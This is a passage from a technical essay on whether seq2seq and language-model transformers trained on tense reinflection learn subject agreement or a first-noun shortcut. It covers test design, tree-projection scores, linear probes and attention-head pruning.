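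A test could use 20 verbs for which the two rules require different forms. Each answer that fits AGREE-SUBJECT multiplies the odds in favour of that rule by 0.95/0.05, or 19, and each that fits AGREE-FIRST divides them by 19. If 19 of the 20 answers fit AGREE-SUBJECT, the odds grow by a factor of $19^{18}$, about $10^{23}$. A split of ten and ten would leave the odds unchanged, but it would be extremely improbable under both hypotheses, so the experimenter should look for a third rule.

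The huge factor assumes that the answers are independent, which is unrealistic. A network that mishandles one sentence of a given pattern will probably mishandle others like it, so 20 sentences of one pattern may provide little more evidence than one or two. Even so, two independent answers would shift the odds by a factor of 361, which is more than the 10,000 shared items can.

The assumption that the slip rate is the same under both hypotheses also matters. If we expected 5% slips from AGREE-SUBJECT and 6% from AGREE-FIRST, then observing 5% on 10,000 shared items would favour AGREE-SUBJECT by about 12,000 to 1. But that conclusion would depend entirely on knowing both slip rates in advance to within a percentage point, and there is no obvious way to find them out.

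The generalisation set is still very informative about AGREE-RECENT. Someone who began by thinking the three rules equally likely should, after seeing a score near 100%, dismiss AGREE-RECENT and raise the probabilities of AGREE-SUBJECT and AGREE-FIRST from one third to one half each.

### Scoring every verb

All-verb accuracy counts a sentence as correct only if every verb in it has the right form. Ahuja and colleagues used it on simple agreement, the task with no transformation, by comparing the probabilities of the two forms at every verb. As a baseline, they calculated the score of AGREE-FIRST, a rule that makes every verb agree with the first noun. It scored 33% rather than zero because it gets a sentence fully right whenever all the verbs belong to the first noun. The language models, which had scored close to 100% on the main verb, did much better than 33% on all verbs, so they had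 evidently learned more than AGREE-FIRST.

This is good evidence about those language models, but the puzzle is about the seq2seq networks trained on tense reinflection. No seq2seq networks were trained on simple agreement, and nobody appears to have published an all-verb score for the ones trained on reinflection.

The simple-agreement models' training data may also have included direct evidence against the AGREE-FIRST shortcut. Ahuja and colleagues built their training set from the sentence types that fit both AGREE-SUBJECT and AGREE-RECENT, and their larger grammar allows relative clauses on objects. By that definition, the set should include sentences like "my zebra sees the yaks that swim", which contradict AGREE-FIRST. The reinflection networks were trained without such evidence if the nouns in their training sentences did all match.

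The missing test should be easy to run, because a reinflection network writes out the whole present-tense sentence and scoring every verb only requires reading more of its output. Ahuja and colleagues instead looked inside the two reinflection networks and found differences that made them doubt the seq2seq score.

DuSell and Cotterell have published something close to the missing test for their own, much smaller language models. They measured how much probability a network assigned to the complete output of each rule. On the original reinflection task, their ordinary transformer gave 7.9% to the exact AGREE-SUBJECT output and 90.5% to the exact AGREE-RECENT output, averaged over the generalisation set and five runs. That leaves at most 1.6% for anything else, including "my zebra that the yaks sees swims", the sort of sentence that only AGREE-FIRST produces. The result shows that the measurement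 can be decisive, but it isn't evidence about a network with a high main-verb score, because these networks had mostly learned AGREE-RECENT.

A version of the task with "do" and "does" gave a more suggestive result. DuSell and Cotterell's best network on it was a transformer with an added stack, a form of memory that returns the most recently stored item first. Its main verb fitted AGREE-SUBJECT 47.6% of the time, but its whole sentence did so only 41.6% of the time. For AGREE-RECENT, the figures were 52.3% and 52.1%. So something else in the sentence was wrong about one time in eight when the main verb agreed with the subject, but almost never when it agreed with the nearest noun. A network that sometimes followed AGREE-FIRST would show this pattern, but other mistakes could also produce it, and the published averages don't show which words were wrong.

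### Moving the subject away from the front

Checking every verb exposes AGREE-FIRST, but it is easy to invent other word-order rules that pass. Here are two:

- **Last-verb rule.** The last verb agrees with the first noun, and any earlier verb agrees with the nearest noun before it.
- **Exception rule.** The first verb after "that" agrees with the nearest noun before it, and every other verb agrees with the first noun.

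Both rules give "see" and "swims" for the sentence about the zebra that the yaks see. The next table applies them to that sentence and three others, with incorrect forms in bold. AGREE-SUBJECT gives the correct forms for all four.

| Correct sentence | AGREE-RECENT | AGREE-FIRST | Last-verb rule | Exception rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| my zebra by the yaks swims | **swim** | swims | swims | swims |
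| my zebra that the yaks see swims | see, **swim** | **sees**, swims | see, swims | see, swims |
| my zebra sees the yaks that swim | sees, swim | sees, **swims** | sees, **swims** | sees, swim |
| near the yaks my zebra by the newt swims | swims | **swim** | **swim** | **swim** |

A relative clause on the object exposes the last-verb rule, because the last verb is no longer the main one. The exception rule still handles these sentences correctly. It would probably get every verb right in every sentence type the papers describe for the reinflection data, so even a perfect all-verb score would not rule it out. The fronted phrase "near the yaks" exposes it by putting another noun before the subject.

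The nouns' numbers must be chosen carefully because a present-tense verb has only two forms here, so a single verb can sort the candidate rules into at most two groups. In the last row of the table, "newt" is singular like "zebra", so an error suggests that the network matched the verb to the first noun. If the phrase were "by the newts", both AGREE-FIRST and AGREE-RECENT would give "swim", and an error would not distinguish the two rules. But that version is useful for catching a different shortcut, in which the verb takes the number that most of the nouns have. A good test set would therefore include every combination. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018) used all four combinations of singular and plural for each pair of nouns, partly because a model might favour plural verbs in any sentence with several nouns.

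Other sentences also keep the subject from being the first noun. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* uses sentences with one clause inside another, like "the yaks say my zebra swims". The main verb, "say", agrees with the first noun, so this works only if someone scores the second verb. *Open Sesame* (2019) tested for the first-noun problem in the language model BERT. It trained classifiers to find the subject in sentences where the subject was always the first noun, then tested them on compounds like "queen bee" and possessives like "queen's bee", where "queen" comes first but "bee" is the subject. For reinflection, the possessive in "my yaks' zebra swims" would also put another noun before the subject.

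A network trained on the existing reinflection data has never seen a sentence that begins with "near", so a failure on one might reflect only unfamiliarity. As with the withheld question-formation sentences, the training data should first include such sentences as copying examples, with "near the yaks my zebra by the newt swam" as both input and output. Copying a past-tense sentence teaches the network nothing about agreement. Present-tense examples in which all the nouns match in number would also be safe. Reinflection networks have so far done about as well without copying, but fronted phrases would be a new structure for them, not just a new combination of singular and plural nouns.

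Adding examples with fronted phrases to the training data would mean training new networks, which might not learn the same rule as the old ones. Qin and colleagues found that even small changes in the mix of training sentences can change which rule a network learns. On question formation, replacing 1% of the copied sentences with simpler ones made hierarchical generalisation much less likely. A test with fronted phrases would therefore show what seq2seq training leads to on richer data. Object-type relative clauses are a better test of what the existing seq2seq networks learned, because those networks saw them in training.

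No finite test can rule out every word-order rule, because it is always possible to add more exceptions to one. Ahuja and colleagues' larger grammar for simple agreement generates 180 sentence types, so a list of those types with the right verb forms would score 100% on every sentence the grammar can produce. But a network trained on ambiguous data is unlikely to learn a particular exception that the data never required. AGREE-FIRST is a more serious candidate because it needs no exceptions and is about as simple as AGREE-RECENT, which many networks did learn.

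### Controls in the other tasks

McCoy and colleagues guarded against this kind of shortcut in question formation by leaving out test sentences whose two auxiliaries differ in number. In "my zebra that the yaks do see does swim", for example, a network could choose "does" just by matching it to the first noun. They also varied the main auxiliary's position across sentence types, so that a network could not find it by position alone.

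The reinflection dataset would have needed new sentence types to solve the problem. The subject is the first noun in every sentence, so no sentence separates the two rules on the main verb, and leaving some out could not have helped.

Some of the other tasks may have similar gaps. In German, the auxiliary of a relative clause comes at the end of the clause, and in the examples that Ahuja and colleagues print, a comma directly follows it, as in "ihr Molch, der gegessen hat, kann lächeln". A network could find the main auxiliary by choosing the one with no comma after it. This rule fits both the printed training example and the test example. Along with the richer grammar, it may partly explain why German questions turned out to be easier than English ones. Ruling it out would require test sentences in which a comma follows the main auxiliary.

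English passivisation has a shortcut that would produce even the complete output correctly. To turn "the zebra upon the yak confused your orangutans" into the passive, a network can swap everything before the verb with everything after it, then adjust the verb and add "by", without ever separating the noun "zebra" from the phrase "upon the yak". Some would call this a simple form of structural knowledge, since the verb divides the subject from the object in these sentences. A network that split the sentence at the first verb would fail on "the zebra that amused the yak confused your orangutans", but the dataset has no such sentences.

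DuSell and Cotterell found a flaw of this sort in a German passivisation task and left the task out of their main results. The second noun phrase is always a direct object with accusative endings in the training data, but it follows a preposition and has dative endings in the generalisation set. The linear rule moves the second noun, but a network that had only moved accusative nouns might pass over a dative one because of its unfamiliar endings. DuSell and Cotterell warn that this can inflate hierarchical scores. Their ordinary transformer moved the correct noun 99.7% of the time.

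### First words and whole sentences

Narrow scores can also hide failures unrelated to a shortcut. On question formation, McCoy and colleagues' network with a tree-structured encoder and decoder got the first word right 99% of the time but the whole question only 69% of the time. All their other networks got almost no whole questions right on the generalisation set, including the GRU with location-based attention, whose first-word accuracy was 78%. A network with an ordinary encoder and a tree-structured decoder reached 90% on the first word but produced no correct sentences in the in-distribution test. Petty and Frank also scored only the first word, because none of their networks succeeded at complete questions on the generalisation set.

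The figures for DuSell and Cotterell's ordinary transformer show how much the gap varies between tasks. The partial score checks the first word of a question, the noun that becomes the subject of a passive, or the main verb in reinflection. For reinflection, the output must also have the right length and the right part of speech in each position. All four networks were nearly perfect on in-distribution sentences.

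| Task | Partial score, hierarchical rule | Whole output, hierarchical rule | Whole output, linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| English questions | 64.5% | 0.5% | 11.2% |
| German questions | 86.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Passivisation | 52.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Tense reinflection | 8.6% | 7.9% | 90.5% |

On English questions, the network assigned about 88% of the probability to outputs that fit neither rule. It began with the first auxiliary, as MOVE-FIRST requires, 35.5% of the time, and in about a third of those cases it completed the question as MOVE-FIRST would. It often began with the main auxiliary, which was the right word to move, but it completed less than 1% of those questions correctly. These results give little reason to say that the network learned MOVE-MAIN.

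Narrow scores can still be reasonable. *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) argues that networks which have to generate whole sentences make errors unrelated to the generalisation under study. A network might learn which auxiliary to move but make a mistake when copying an unfamiliar relative clause, and it would be wrong to count that as a failure to learn the rule. The study avoids this problem by having its networks judge whether a sentence contains an agreement error instead of generating sentences. In question formation, a network may therefore have learned the rule despite a low score on complete outputs, though a high score on the first word doesn't show that it can apply the rule.

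This defence is much weaker for reinflection. The output is the input with its verbs changed, so a network has little opportunity to lose track of its position in the sentence, and the partial and whole-output scores in the last row are nearly the same. Scoring the whole sentence would have added hardly any noise, and it would have included the verbs that AGREE-FIRST gets wrong.

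## What differs inside the two models that scored alike?

To check their suspicion about the seq2seq score, Ahuja and colleagues used two measures to compare the vectors inside a language-modelling network and a seq2seq network. The tree score estimates how closely a network's processing of a sentence resembles combining words into phrases, and those phrases into larger ones. The linear probe tests whether a simple classifier can identify a word's grammatical category from its vector. The two networks had very different results on both measures.

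### How tree projection works

The tree score comes from tree projection, which Murty, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* (2022), a year before their work on grokking. The method relies on the fact that a tree-structured network computes its vector for "my zebra" from "my" and "zebra" alone, so the phrase gets the same vector in every sentence. In a transformer, attention can bring in information from any word it has access to. But if a transformer processes a sentence roughly as a tree-structured network would, hiding the rest of the sentence should barely change its vectors for the words in a phrase.

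The method works as follows:

1. Run the network on the whole sentence. For a given span (any run of neighbouring words), add up the final-layer vectors of its words.
2. Run the network again with its attention masked, so that the words in the span cannot draw on words outside it, and add up their vectors again.
3. Measure the distance between the two sums.
4. Do the same for every span in the sentence and enter the distances in a table, called a chart.
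5. Among all the ways of dividing the sentence into a binary tree, find the one whose spans have the smallest total distance. This tree is the projection.
6. Subtract that total from the average total over random trees. The result, averaged over sentences, is the tree score.

Murty and colleagues call the distance in the third step span contextual invariance, or SCI. The name is a little confusing, because a higher value means that the span's vectors are less invariant. For a span $p$ in a sentence $S$,

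$$\text{SCI}(S, p) = 1 - \frac{v \cdot \tilde{v}}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert \tilde{v} \rVert},$$

where $v$ is the sum computed in context and $\tilde{v}$ the sum computed with the mask. The value is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The total for a tree $T$, written $\text{SCI}(S, T)$, is the sum over the spans in the tree, and the tree score for one sentence is

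$$\text{average over random } T \text{ of } \text{SCI}(S, T) \; - \; \min_T \text{SCI}(S, T).$$

Take the four-word sentence "my zebra saw yaks", with invented distances:

| Span | Distance |
|---|---|
| my zebra | 0.10 |
| zebra saw | 0.50 |
| saw yaks | 0.20 |
| my zebra saw | 0.40 |
| zebra saw yaks | 0.60 |

Four words can form five binary trees. Each contains the four single words and the whole sentence, so these contribute equally to every total and cancel out in the subtraction. That leaves two spans per tree:

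| Tree | Distances | Total |
|---|---|---|
| (my zebra) (saw yaks) | 0.10 + 0.20 | 0.30 |
| ((my zebra) saw) yaks | 0.10 + 0.40 | 0.50 |
| my (zebra (saw yaks)) | 0.20 + 0.60 | 0.80 |
| (my (zebra saw)) yaks | 0.50 + 0.40 | 0.90 |
| my ((zebra saw) yaks) | 0.50 + 0.60 | 1.10 |

The projection is the tree at the top, which separates the subject from the verb phrase as a linguist would. The average total is 0.72, so the tree score is 0.72 − 0.30 = 0.42.

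A ten-word sentence has 4,862 binary trees but only 55 spans, so filling the chart and building the tree from it takes much less computation than listing all the trees. Murty and colleagues simplify further with a greedy search. Starting from the whole sentence, it chooses the split whose two parts have the smallest combined distance, then does the same within each part. For the average, they compare each chosen split with a random split of the same span instead of sampling complete trees. If each word in the example has a distance of 0.25, the three possible first splits have combined distances of 0.85, 0.30 and 0.65, which average 0.60. The search finds the same tree as before, but this way of computing the score gives 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 instead of 0.42.

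The score also depends on how much context affects the vectors overall. If every distance in the example were half as large, the best tree would be the same but the score would be 0.21. A network can score zero either because context affects every span equally, so that no tree is better than another, or because context doesn't affect the vectors at all, so that every distance is zero. Murty and colleagues subtract the average partly because of the second case, since a network that processed each word in isolation would otherwise look perfectly tree-like.

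### The upper bound and its assumption

Murty and colleagues justify the method with a theorem: when the best possible tree-structured network imitates the transformer, its error, summed over all the spans, is no larger than the total distance along the trees that minimize it. To prove this, they take a tree-structured network big enough to produce, for every span, exactly the vector that the transformer produces when the rest of the sentence is hidden. This network's error is the total distance by definition, and the best possible network must do at least as well.

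A small total therefore guarantees that a good tree-structured imitation exists, but one can also exist when the total is large, because a tree-structured network does not have to use the masked vectors. Suppose a phrase has the vector (1, 0) in one sentence and (0.8, 0.6) in another, while its masked vector is (0.6, −0.8). The cosine distances from the masked vector are 0.4 and 1, for a total of 1.4. A vector halfway between the two contextual ones would have a total of about 0.1. So the method can make a network look far less tree-like than it is.

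To rule this out, Murty and colleagues must assume that no other vector has a smaller total distance to a span's contextual vectors than the masked one. The bound is then exact. They tested the assumption on encoders for three tasks, and it held approximately for two. It may fail elsewhere, because a network trained on complete sentences has never had to process a phrase with everything around it hidden, and the vectors it produces then may be unlike its usual ones.

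The theorem is also about the total distance, whereas the tree score is a difference between totals. A network that processed every word in isolation would have a tree score of zero, even though a tree-structured network could imitate it perfectly. A low tree score therefore means that the tree with the smallest total distance is not much better than a random one, but a tree may still fit the network.

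### The two reinflection networks

In the language-modelling network that Ahuja and colleagues trained on tense reinflection, the tree score kept rising during training, consistent with the 2023 grokking study's results for language models. The seq2seq network's tree score stayed low throughout, even though it reached high main-verb accuracy.

The two models differed even more when Ahuja and colleagues probed them with linear classifiers trained to identify each word's category (such as "singular noun" for "walrus") from its final-layer vector. The classifiers were right 99% of the time for the language model and 50% for the seq2seq network.

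Ahuja and colleagues left these results out of the journal version of their paper, along with the footnote in which they questioned the seq2seq score. The journal version still describes seq2seq as performing well on reinflection.

In the same appendix as the tree scores, Ahuja and colleagues report training seq2seq networks for reinflection with various numbers of encoder and decoder layers. Only the networks with six of each generalised well, with some seeds reaching 100%. This may partly explain why Petty and Frank's three-layer transformers followed AGREE-RECENT, since changing the depth alone was enough to make Ahuja and colleagues' networks fail. The experiment doesn't show which rule the successful networks learned. Both AGREE-FIRST and AGREE-RECENT are simple enough that a shallow network should be able to represent them, but depth might affect which one a network learns.

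### What a network following AGREE-FIRST would look like

A seq2seq network can follow AGREE-FIRST without combining any words into phrases. When the decoder is about to write a verb, it can attend to the encoder's vector for the first noun, check whether that noun is singular or plural, and choose the ending accordingly. The encoder would need to do little except mark each word's position. Its vectors could remain almost independent of context, which would make all the distances small and the tree score low. So we would expect the low score if the seq2seq network had learned the shortcut.

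But other rules could produce it too. AGREE-RECENT needs no phrases either, and only the network's high main-verb accuracy rules it out here. More importantly, a seq2seq network could follow AGREE-SUBJECT and still have an encoder with a low tree score if it identified the subject in its six-layer decoder. Murty and colleagues anticipated this in their own experiments and gave all their networks only two decoder layers, so that most of the sentence processing would happen in the encoder, where they measured it.

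The language model's rising tree score is also compatible with more than one rule. A language model has to predict the input sentence as well as the output, and phrase vectors may help with that. It could build them for this purpose and still choose the main verb's ending based on the first noun. The tree score covers how the model builds vectors for the whole sentence, and agreement is only a small part of that.

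### What the probe could have picked up

The 50% result is puzzling for a different reason. "Walrus" is always a singular noun, so a classifier can assign its category by identifying the word, without any information about the rest of the sentence. A seq2seq network that reproduces in-distribution sentences almost perfectly must carry each word's identity from input to output, so this information has to be somewhere in the network.

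If the probed vectors came from the encoder, the decoder received its information about the input through those same vectors. In that case, the probe must have failed either because a linear classifier could not use the information in that form, or because the encoder had moved some of it to the vectors of other words. We would learn little about agreement from either explanation.

If the vectors came from the decoder, the result is easier to understand. The decoder uses the final-layer vector at each position to choose the next word, so that vector might not preserve the current word's category. A language model also uses its final layer to predict the next word, but the current word's category helps it do so. After "my", for example, the next word in these sentences is a noun. The decoder of a reinflection network can copy the next word from the input, so it has much less need for grammatical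 categories.

Either way, the result does not fit AGREE-FIRST especially well. To follow that rule, a network must keep track of whether the first noun is singular or plural, which is part of what the probe was meant to recover. The network could keep this information for the first noun and lose it for the other words, and a single average over all words would not reveal this. The average is also not very far above what guessing could achieve. In "my zebra by the yaks swam", two of the six words are determiners, so a classifier that ignored the vectors and always answered "determiner" would be right a third of the time.

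For the same reason, the language model's 99% is limited evidence that it uses word categories to find the subject of a verb. The result shows that each word's category is easy to read from the final layer, as one might expect of a network trained to predict what comes next, but a network could make this information available without using it.

### Unequal comparisons

The two networks differ in ways that could affect the measurements regardless of the rule they follow. It is unclear which part of the seq2seq network was examined. Ahuja and colleagues refer to the "final layer" for the probe, but a seq2seq network has two, one at the end of the encoder and one at the end of the decoder. Ahuja's instructions in the paper's code repository, *Transformers Hierarchical Generalization*, cover training, pruning and comparing grammars, but not tree scores or probes.

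Indirect evidence suggests that the seq2seq network's tree scores came from its encoder. The commands in *Tree Projections*, Murty's published implementation of the method, specify the encoder's depth. Ahuja sets the number of layers in the decoder-only language models with an option called "encoder_n_layers", so a tool written for encoders would work on both networks if it used the seq2seq network's encoder and ignored its decoder. If so, the comparison was between the whole language model and only the encoder of the seq2seq network.

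The direction of attention is a more serious complication. Unlike words in a standard encoder, words in the language model can draw only on earlier words, so hiding the words after a span doesn't change the span's vectors. A span at the beginning of the sentence has no earlier words to hide, so its distance is zero whatever the network has learned.

The four-word example can show what this does to the score. Suppose a network with this restriction has the same distances as before, except that "my", "my zebra" and "my zebra saw" now have a distance of zero:

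| | Every word visible | Earlier words only |
|---|---|---|
| Best tree, exact search | (my zebra) (saw yaks) | ((my zebra) saw) yaks |
| Tree score, exact search | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Best tree, greedy search | (my zebra) (saw yaks) | (my zebra) (saw yaks) |
| Tree score, greedy search | 0.30 | 0.15 |

With an exact search, the restriction raises the score and changes the best tree to one that groups the verb with its subject instead of its object. The tree that adds one word at a time from the left will always have the smallest possible total in a network with this restriction, because all of its larger spans start at the beginning of the sentence. With the greedy search, the tree stays the same but the score falls by half. So the restriction did not necessarily bias the comparison in favour of the language model, but the two networks' scores are not on a common scale. If Ahuja and colleagues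 applied the published definition without adapting it, the difference between the scores is hard to interpret. The change over training within each network is somewhat safer to use, because the direction of attention stays the same.

Depth raises a similar problem because of how the masking works. Murty and colleagues choose a threshold layer, let the words draw on the whole sentence up to that layer, and apply the mask only in the layers above it. The resulting vectors are free of context only if the threshold is zero, but other thresholds often gave trees that were closer to the correct parses. For their seq2seq networks, they chose the threshold whose trees best matched the correct parses. A threshold at the second layer would leave two masked layers in the 4-layer language model and four in a 6-layer encoder. With fewer masked layers, the rest of the sentence can affect the "context-free"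 vectors more, which tends to make the distances smaller.

A prefix language-modelling network would be a better comparison for the language model than the seq2seq network, because it differs from the language model only in the loss. If its tree score and probe accuracy were also low, that would be good evidence that predicting the input words produces the language model's high values. That result would not show which rule the seq2seq network follows, because the prefix networks had much lower main-verb accuracy on this task.

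### Seq2seq encoders that became tree-like

A low tree score is not an inevitable result of seq2seq training. All of Murty and colleagues' main experiments used the seq2seq objective, on three tasks:

- **COGS.** The network translates English sentences from an artificial grammar into logical formulas. "The ball was found" becomes a formula stating that something is a ball and that it is the thing found. There are about 24,000 training examples.
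- **M-PCFGSET.** The input is a nested series of operations on lists, such as "reverse" or "repeat", and the output is the list that results. There are about 66,000 training examples.
- **GeoQuery.** The network turns questions about American geography into database queries. There are only 434 training examples.

The encoders trained for each task had 2, 4 and 6 layers, except that the 6-layer one was left out on GeoQuery because it overfitted. Seven of the eight remaining encoders became more tree-like during training, all but the 4-layer encoder on GeoQuery. On COGS and the list task, the projected trees also moved closer to the correct parses.

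These encoders had the same number of attention heads and the same vector size as the ones Ahuja and colleagues used, and some had the same depth. So neither the objective nor the encoder-decoder design prevents a network from processing sentences in a tree-like way. The task is a likelier explanation for the difference. To produce a logical formula or carry out nested operations on a list, a network has to work out which parts of the input belong together. In reinflection, sentence structure could matter only for choosing the verb form, and in training the network can make that choice without it.

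Murty and colleagues also trained encoders without any output task, by hiding 15% of the words in each COGS or GeoQuery sentence and training the encoder to recover them. This is closer to language modelling than to seq2seq because the network learns only from the sentences themselves, although it sees the words on both sides of each gap. Most of the COGS encoders did not become more tree-like. According to the text, one of the three did, as did both GeoQuery encoders, but a caption gives the total as two out of five rather than three. None of the projected trees moved closer to the correct parses.

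Training on the words of a sentence is evidently not enough to produce a high tree score, at least with this little data. Murty and colleagues partly attribute the result to the small datasets, and Ahuja and colleagues' language model was trained on 100,000 pairs. But the two sets of experiments make it hard to attribute the difference between the reinflection networks to the objective alone, because seq2seq encoders became tree-like when the output depended heavily on structure, and encoders trained to predict words often did not.

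### Tree-like, but along which tree?

To follow AGREE-SUBJECT, a network has to treat "my zebra by the yaks" as a phrase whose main noun is "zebra". A high tree score shows only that some tree fits the network's processing better than a random one would, and that tree may not be the one the rule requires.

Murty and colleagues measured how well the projected trees matched the correct parses, using a score that combines how many of the projected phrases are correct with how many of the correct phrases the projection finds. They compared this with three baselines that ignore the network entirely:

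| Trees | COGS | M-PCFGSET | GeoQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree projection | 75.6 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| Always branching to the right | 75.2 | 58.1 | 69.7 |
| Random | 44.9 | 26.8 | 41.0 |
| Always branching to the left | 30.2 | 17.9 | 26.0 |

The projected trees are better than random ones on all three tasks. But a right-branching tree, which splits off one word at a time from the left, does almost exactly as well on COGS and much better on the other two. This is a demanding baseline because English phrases tend to branch to the right. The result is still poor, given that the method was tuned on correct parses and the checkpoints were chosen because their trees best matched the parses on the training data.

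Another experiment gives more reason to believe that the trees reflect how words affect one another inside the network. Murty and colleagues added a little random noise to one word's vector at the bottom of the network and measured how much another word's final vector changed. They compared pairs of words within the same projected phrase with pairs the same distance apart but in different phrases. In six of the eight encoders, the noise had a significantly larger effect when both words were in the same phrase. When the phrases came from random trees, it made little difference whether the two words shared a phrase.

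For reinflection, the artificial grammar supplies the correct parse of every sentence, so it would be easy to compare the projected trees with those parses. This would test AGREE-SUBJECT more directly than the tree score does. The comparison would be most useful if limited to the phrases that matter for agreement, such as "my zebra by the yaks", since a network could lose points for dividing the object wrongly and still find the subject.

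Murty and colleagues also trained a more powerful probe, a one-layer transformer decoder, to write out the correct parse from an encoder's vectors. Its accuracy rose early in training and levelled off after about 4,000 steps on COGS and 50,000 on the list task, while the projected trees kept improving. On the list task, the projected trees were even more accurate than the probe's parses, although only the probe was trained on correct parses. A network's vectors can therefore contain information about structure before its processing becomes very tree-like. For the reinflection networks, this means the probe and the tree score measure different things, so a high value on one does not confirm a high value on the other.

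### Tree scores as predictors of generalisation

The best argument for tree scores is that they have predicted how well networks generalise. Murty and colleagues trained 4-layer encoders on COGS and GeoQuery from five random seeds and saved the networks at regular intervals. For each saved network, they measured the tree score, in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on a harder test set with new combinations of familiar parts. They calculated rank correlations, which measure how consistently two quantities rise and fall together. On both tasks, the tree score correlated more strongly with accuracy on the harder test than in-distribution accuracy did. They left out the list task because in-distribution accuracy predicted generalisation perfectly there.

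The tree score may have part of this advantage only because in-distribution accuracy often reaches its maximum early and cannot track later improvement. Anything that keeps rising during training will then correlate better with late generalisation, and the number of training steps might do just as well as the tree score. This objection applies mainly to COGS, where the tree score rose steadily. It is less convincing for GeoQuery, because the 4-layer encoder was the one whose tree score did not rise over training, yet the tree score still had the stronger correlation with generalisation.

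Murty and colleagues suggest choosing the network with the highest tree score when several saved networks do equally well on in-distribution examples and no harder test is available. For the reinflection networks, this advice would favour the language model, and its prediction would appear to be wrong, since the seq2seq network scored about as well on the generalisation set. Either the tree score failed as a predictor here, or main-verb accuracy failed to measure whether the network had generalised hierarchically. The dataset's flaw is an independent reason to suspect main-verb accuracy. Without that flaw, the tree score would not be a strong enough reason to dismiss a high test score.

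Some evidence also suggests that tree-like processing does not help much with agreement. *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* tested pretrained networks whose attention is designed to build trees. These networks were only slightly better than comparable ordinary transformers at the hierarchical generalisations tested, a much smaller benefit than one would expect from genuinely tree-structured processing. This does not contradict the correlations on COGS and GeoQuery, where the trees emerged through training rather than by design, but it is a reason not to treat tree-like processing and correct agreement as the same thing.

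### How much the low score should count

A low tree score should change the odds between AGREE-SUBJECT and AGREE-FIRST according to how likely that score is under each rule. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a seq2seq network would have a low score 95% of the time if it followed AGREE-FIRST and 10% of the time if it followed AGREE-SUBJECT. A low score would then favour AGREE-FIRST by 9.5 to 1, and someone who started with even odds should end up about 90% confident that the network learned the shortcut. But a network that followed AGREE-SUBJECT could easily have a low score too if it handled agreement in its decoder. If networks following AGREE-SUBJECT had low scores half of the time, the ratio would be only 1.9 to 1, and the confidence about 66%.

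The second probability is the important unknown, and an experiment could estimate it. Researchers could train seq2seq networks with six encoder and six decoder layers on reinflection data that include sentences like "my zebra that the yaks see swims", so that AGREE-FIRST no longer fits the data. After confirming that the networks had learned to make every verb agree with its subject, they would measure the networks' tree scores and repeat the probe. High values would show that these measurements can detect the hierarchical rule in a seq2seq network, which would make the original network's low values much stronger evidence that it had not learned that rule. If the new networks also had low values, the ratio would be close to 1, and the case against the original network would rest almost entirely on the fact that the first noun in its test sentences was always the subject.

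## Can one network contain several rules at once?

Accuracy and tree scores each give one number for a whole network, but different parts of the network may favour different rules. Ahuja and colleagues looked for such parts by pruning, which means switching off components of a trained network and testing what remains. They pruned only language models and report the results most fully for question formation, where the competing rules are MOVE-MAIN and MOVE-FIRST.

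### How the pruning works

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which work in parallel. The question-formation models have 6 layers of 8 heads, or 48 heads in total. Ahuja and colleagues attached a gate to each head, a number that multiplies the head's output. They froze the network's weights and trained only the gates, for 10,000 steps. By the end, every gate was either open, leaving the head's output unchanged, or closed, setting it to zero. The network without its closed heads is a subnetwork.

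In outline, training the gates means minimising

$$L(g) + \lambda N(g),$$

where $g$ stands for the gate settings, $L(g)$ is the prediction loss with those settings, $N(g)$ is the number of open gates, and $\lambda$ is 0.015. The second term is a penalty that closes any head that doesn't reduce the loss enough to justify keeping it. For question formation, the loss covers only the first word of the question, where the two rules disagree.

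Gradient descent makes small adjustments, which an on-off gate does not allow. The usual solution is to make each gate random during training and adjust its probabilities. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021), a random number $s$ between 0 and 1 gives a gate value of $\min(1, \max(0, 1.2s - 0.1))$. The gate is fully closed if $s$ is below 1/12 and fully open if it is above 11/12, so training can push the gate to either state.

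Ahuja and colleagues used three methods, which differ only in the data used to compute $L(g)$. The table shows each method's effect on a network trained for 15,000 steps, a twentieth of the full training run.

| Method | How it sets the gates | Generalisation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | – | 30% |
| Train-prune | minimises the loss on the ambiguous training data | 23% |
| Gen-prune | minimises the loss on 1% of the generalisation set (100 sentences) | 100% |
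| Train\Gen-prune | minimises the loss on the training data and maximises it on the same 1% | 0% |

Train-prune removed about 80% of the heads without hurting in-distribution performance, so the training task needs only a few of them. Gen-prune produced a subnetwork that always began the question with the right auxiliary, while the full network did so less than a third of the time. The gates were fitted to only 100 of the 10,000 test sentences, so the subnetwork could not have reached that score by memorising answers.

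The subnetwork from Train\Gen-prune was perfect on in-distribution sentences and always wrong on the generalisation set. Ahuja and colleagues treat it as equivalent to MOVE-FIRST. It probably is, but a score of 0% shows only that the subnetwork never chose the main auxiliary. Maximising the loss rewards any wrong choice among the four auxiliaries, including ones that are not in the sentence. Counting how often the subnetwork chose the first auxiliary would show whether it followed MOVE-FIRST.

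### Two rules from early in training

Ahuja and colleagues repeated the pruning on copies of the network saved every 1,000 steps. They could first find a linear subnetwork after about 6,000 steps of training and a hierarchical one after about 9,000, when the full network still scored only 5%. Each step uses eight examples, so both appeared before the network had seen as many examples as the training set contains. Apart from some spikes in the linear subnetwork's score during the first third of training, both could still be found until the end, even as the full network moved towards MOVE-MAIN.

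This suggests that the network acquired what it needed for the hierarchical rule early on, but generalised late because that rule took longer to dominate the output.

For example, suppose one group of heads adds 2 to the score of the main auxiliary, and another adds 3 to the score of the first auxiliary. In "my walrus who doesn't sing does move", "doesn't" scores 3 and "does" scores 2, so the full network follows MOVE-FIRST. Removing the second group makes it follow MOVE-MAIN. In the training sentence "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait", both groups support "does", so removing either one doesn't change the output. If further training raises the first group's contribution from 2 to 4, the full network will switch to MOVE-MAIN, but the second group will remain and pruning could still find it.

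### When the data fit only one rule

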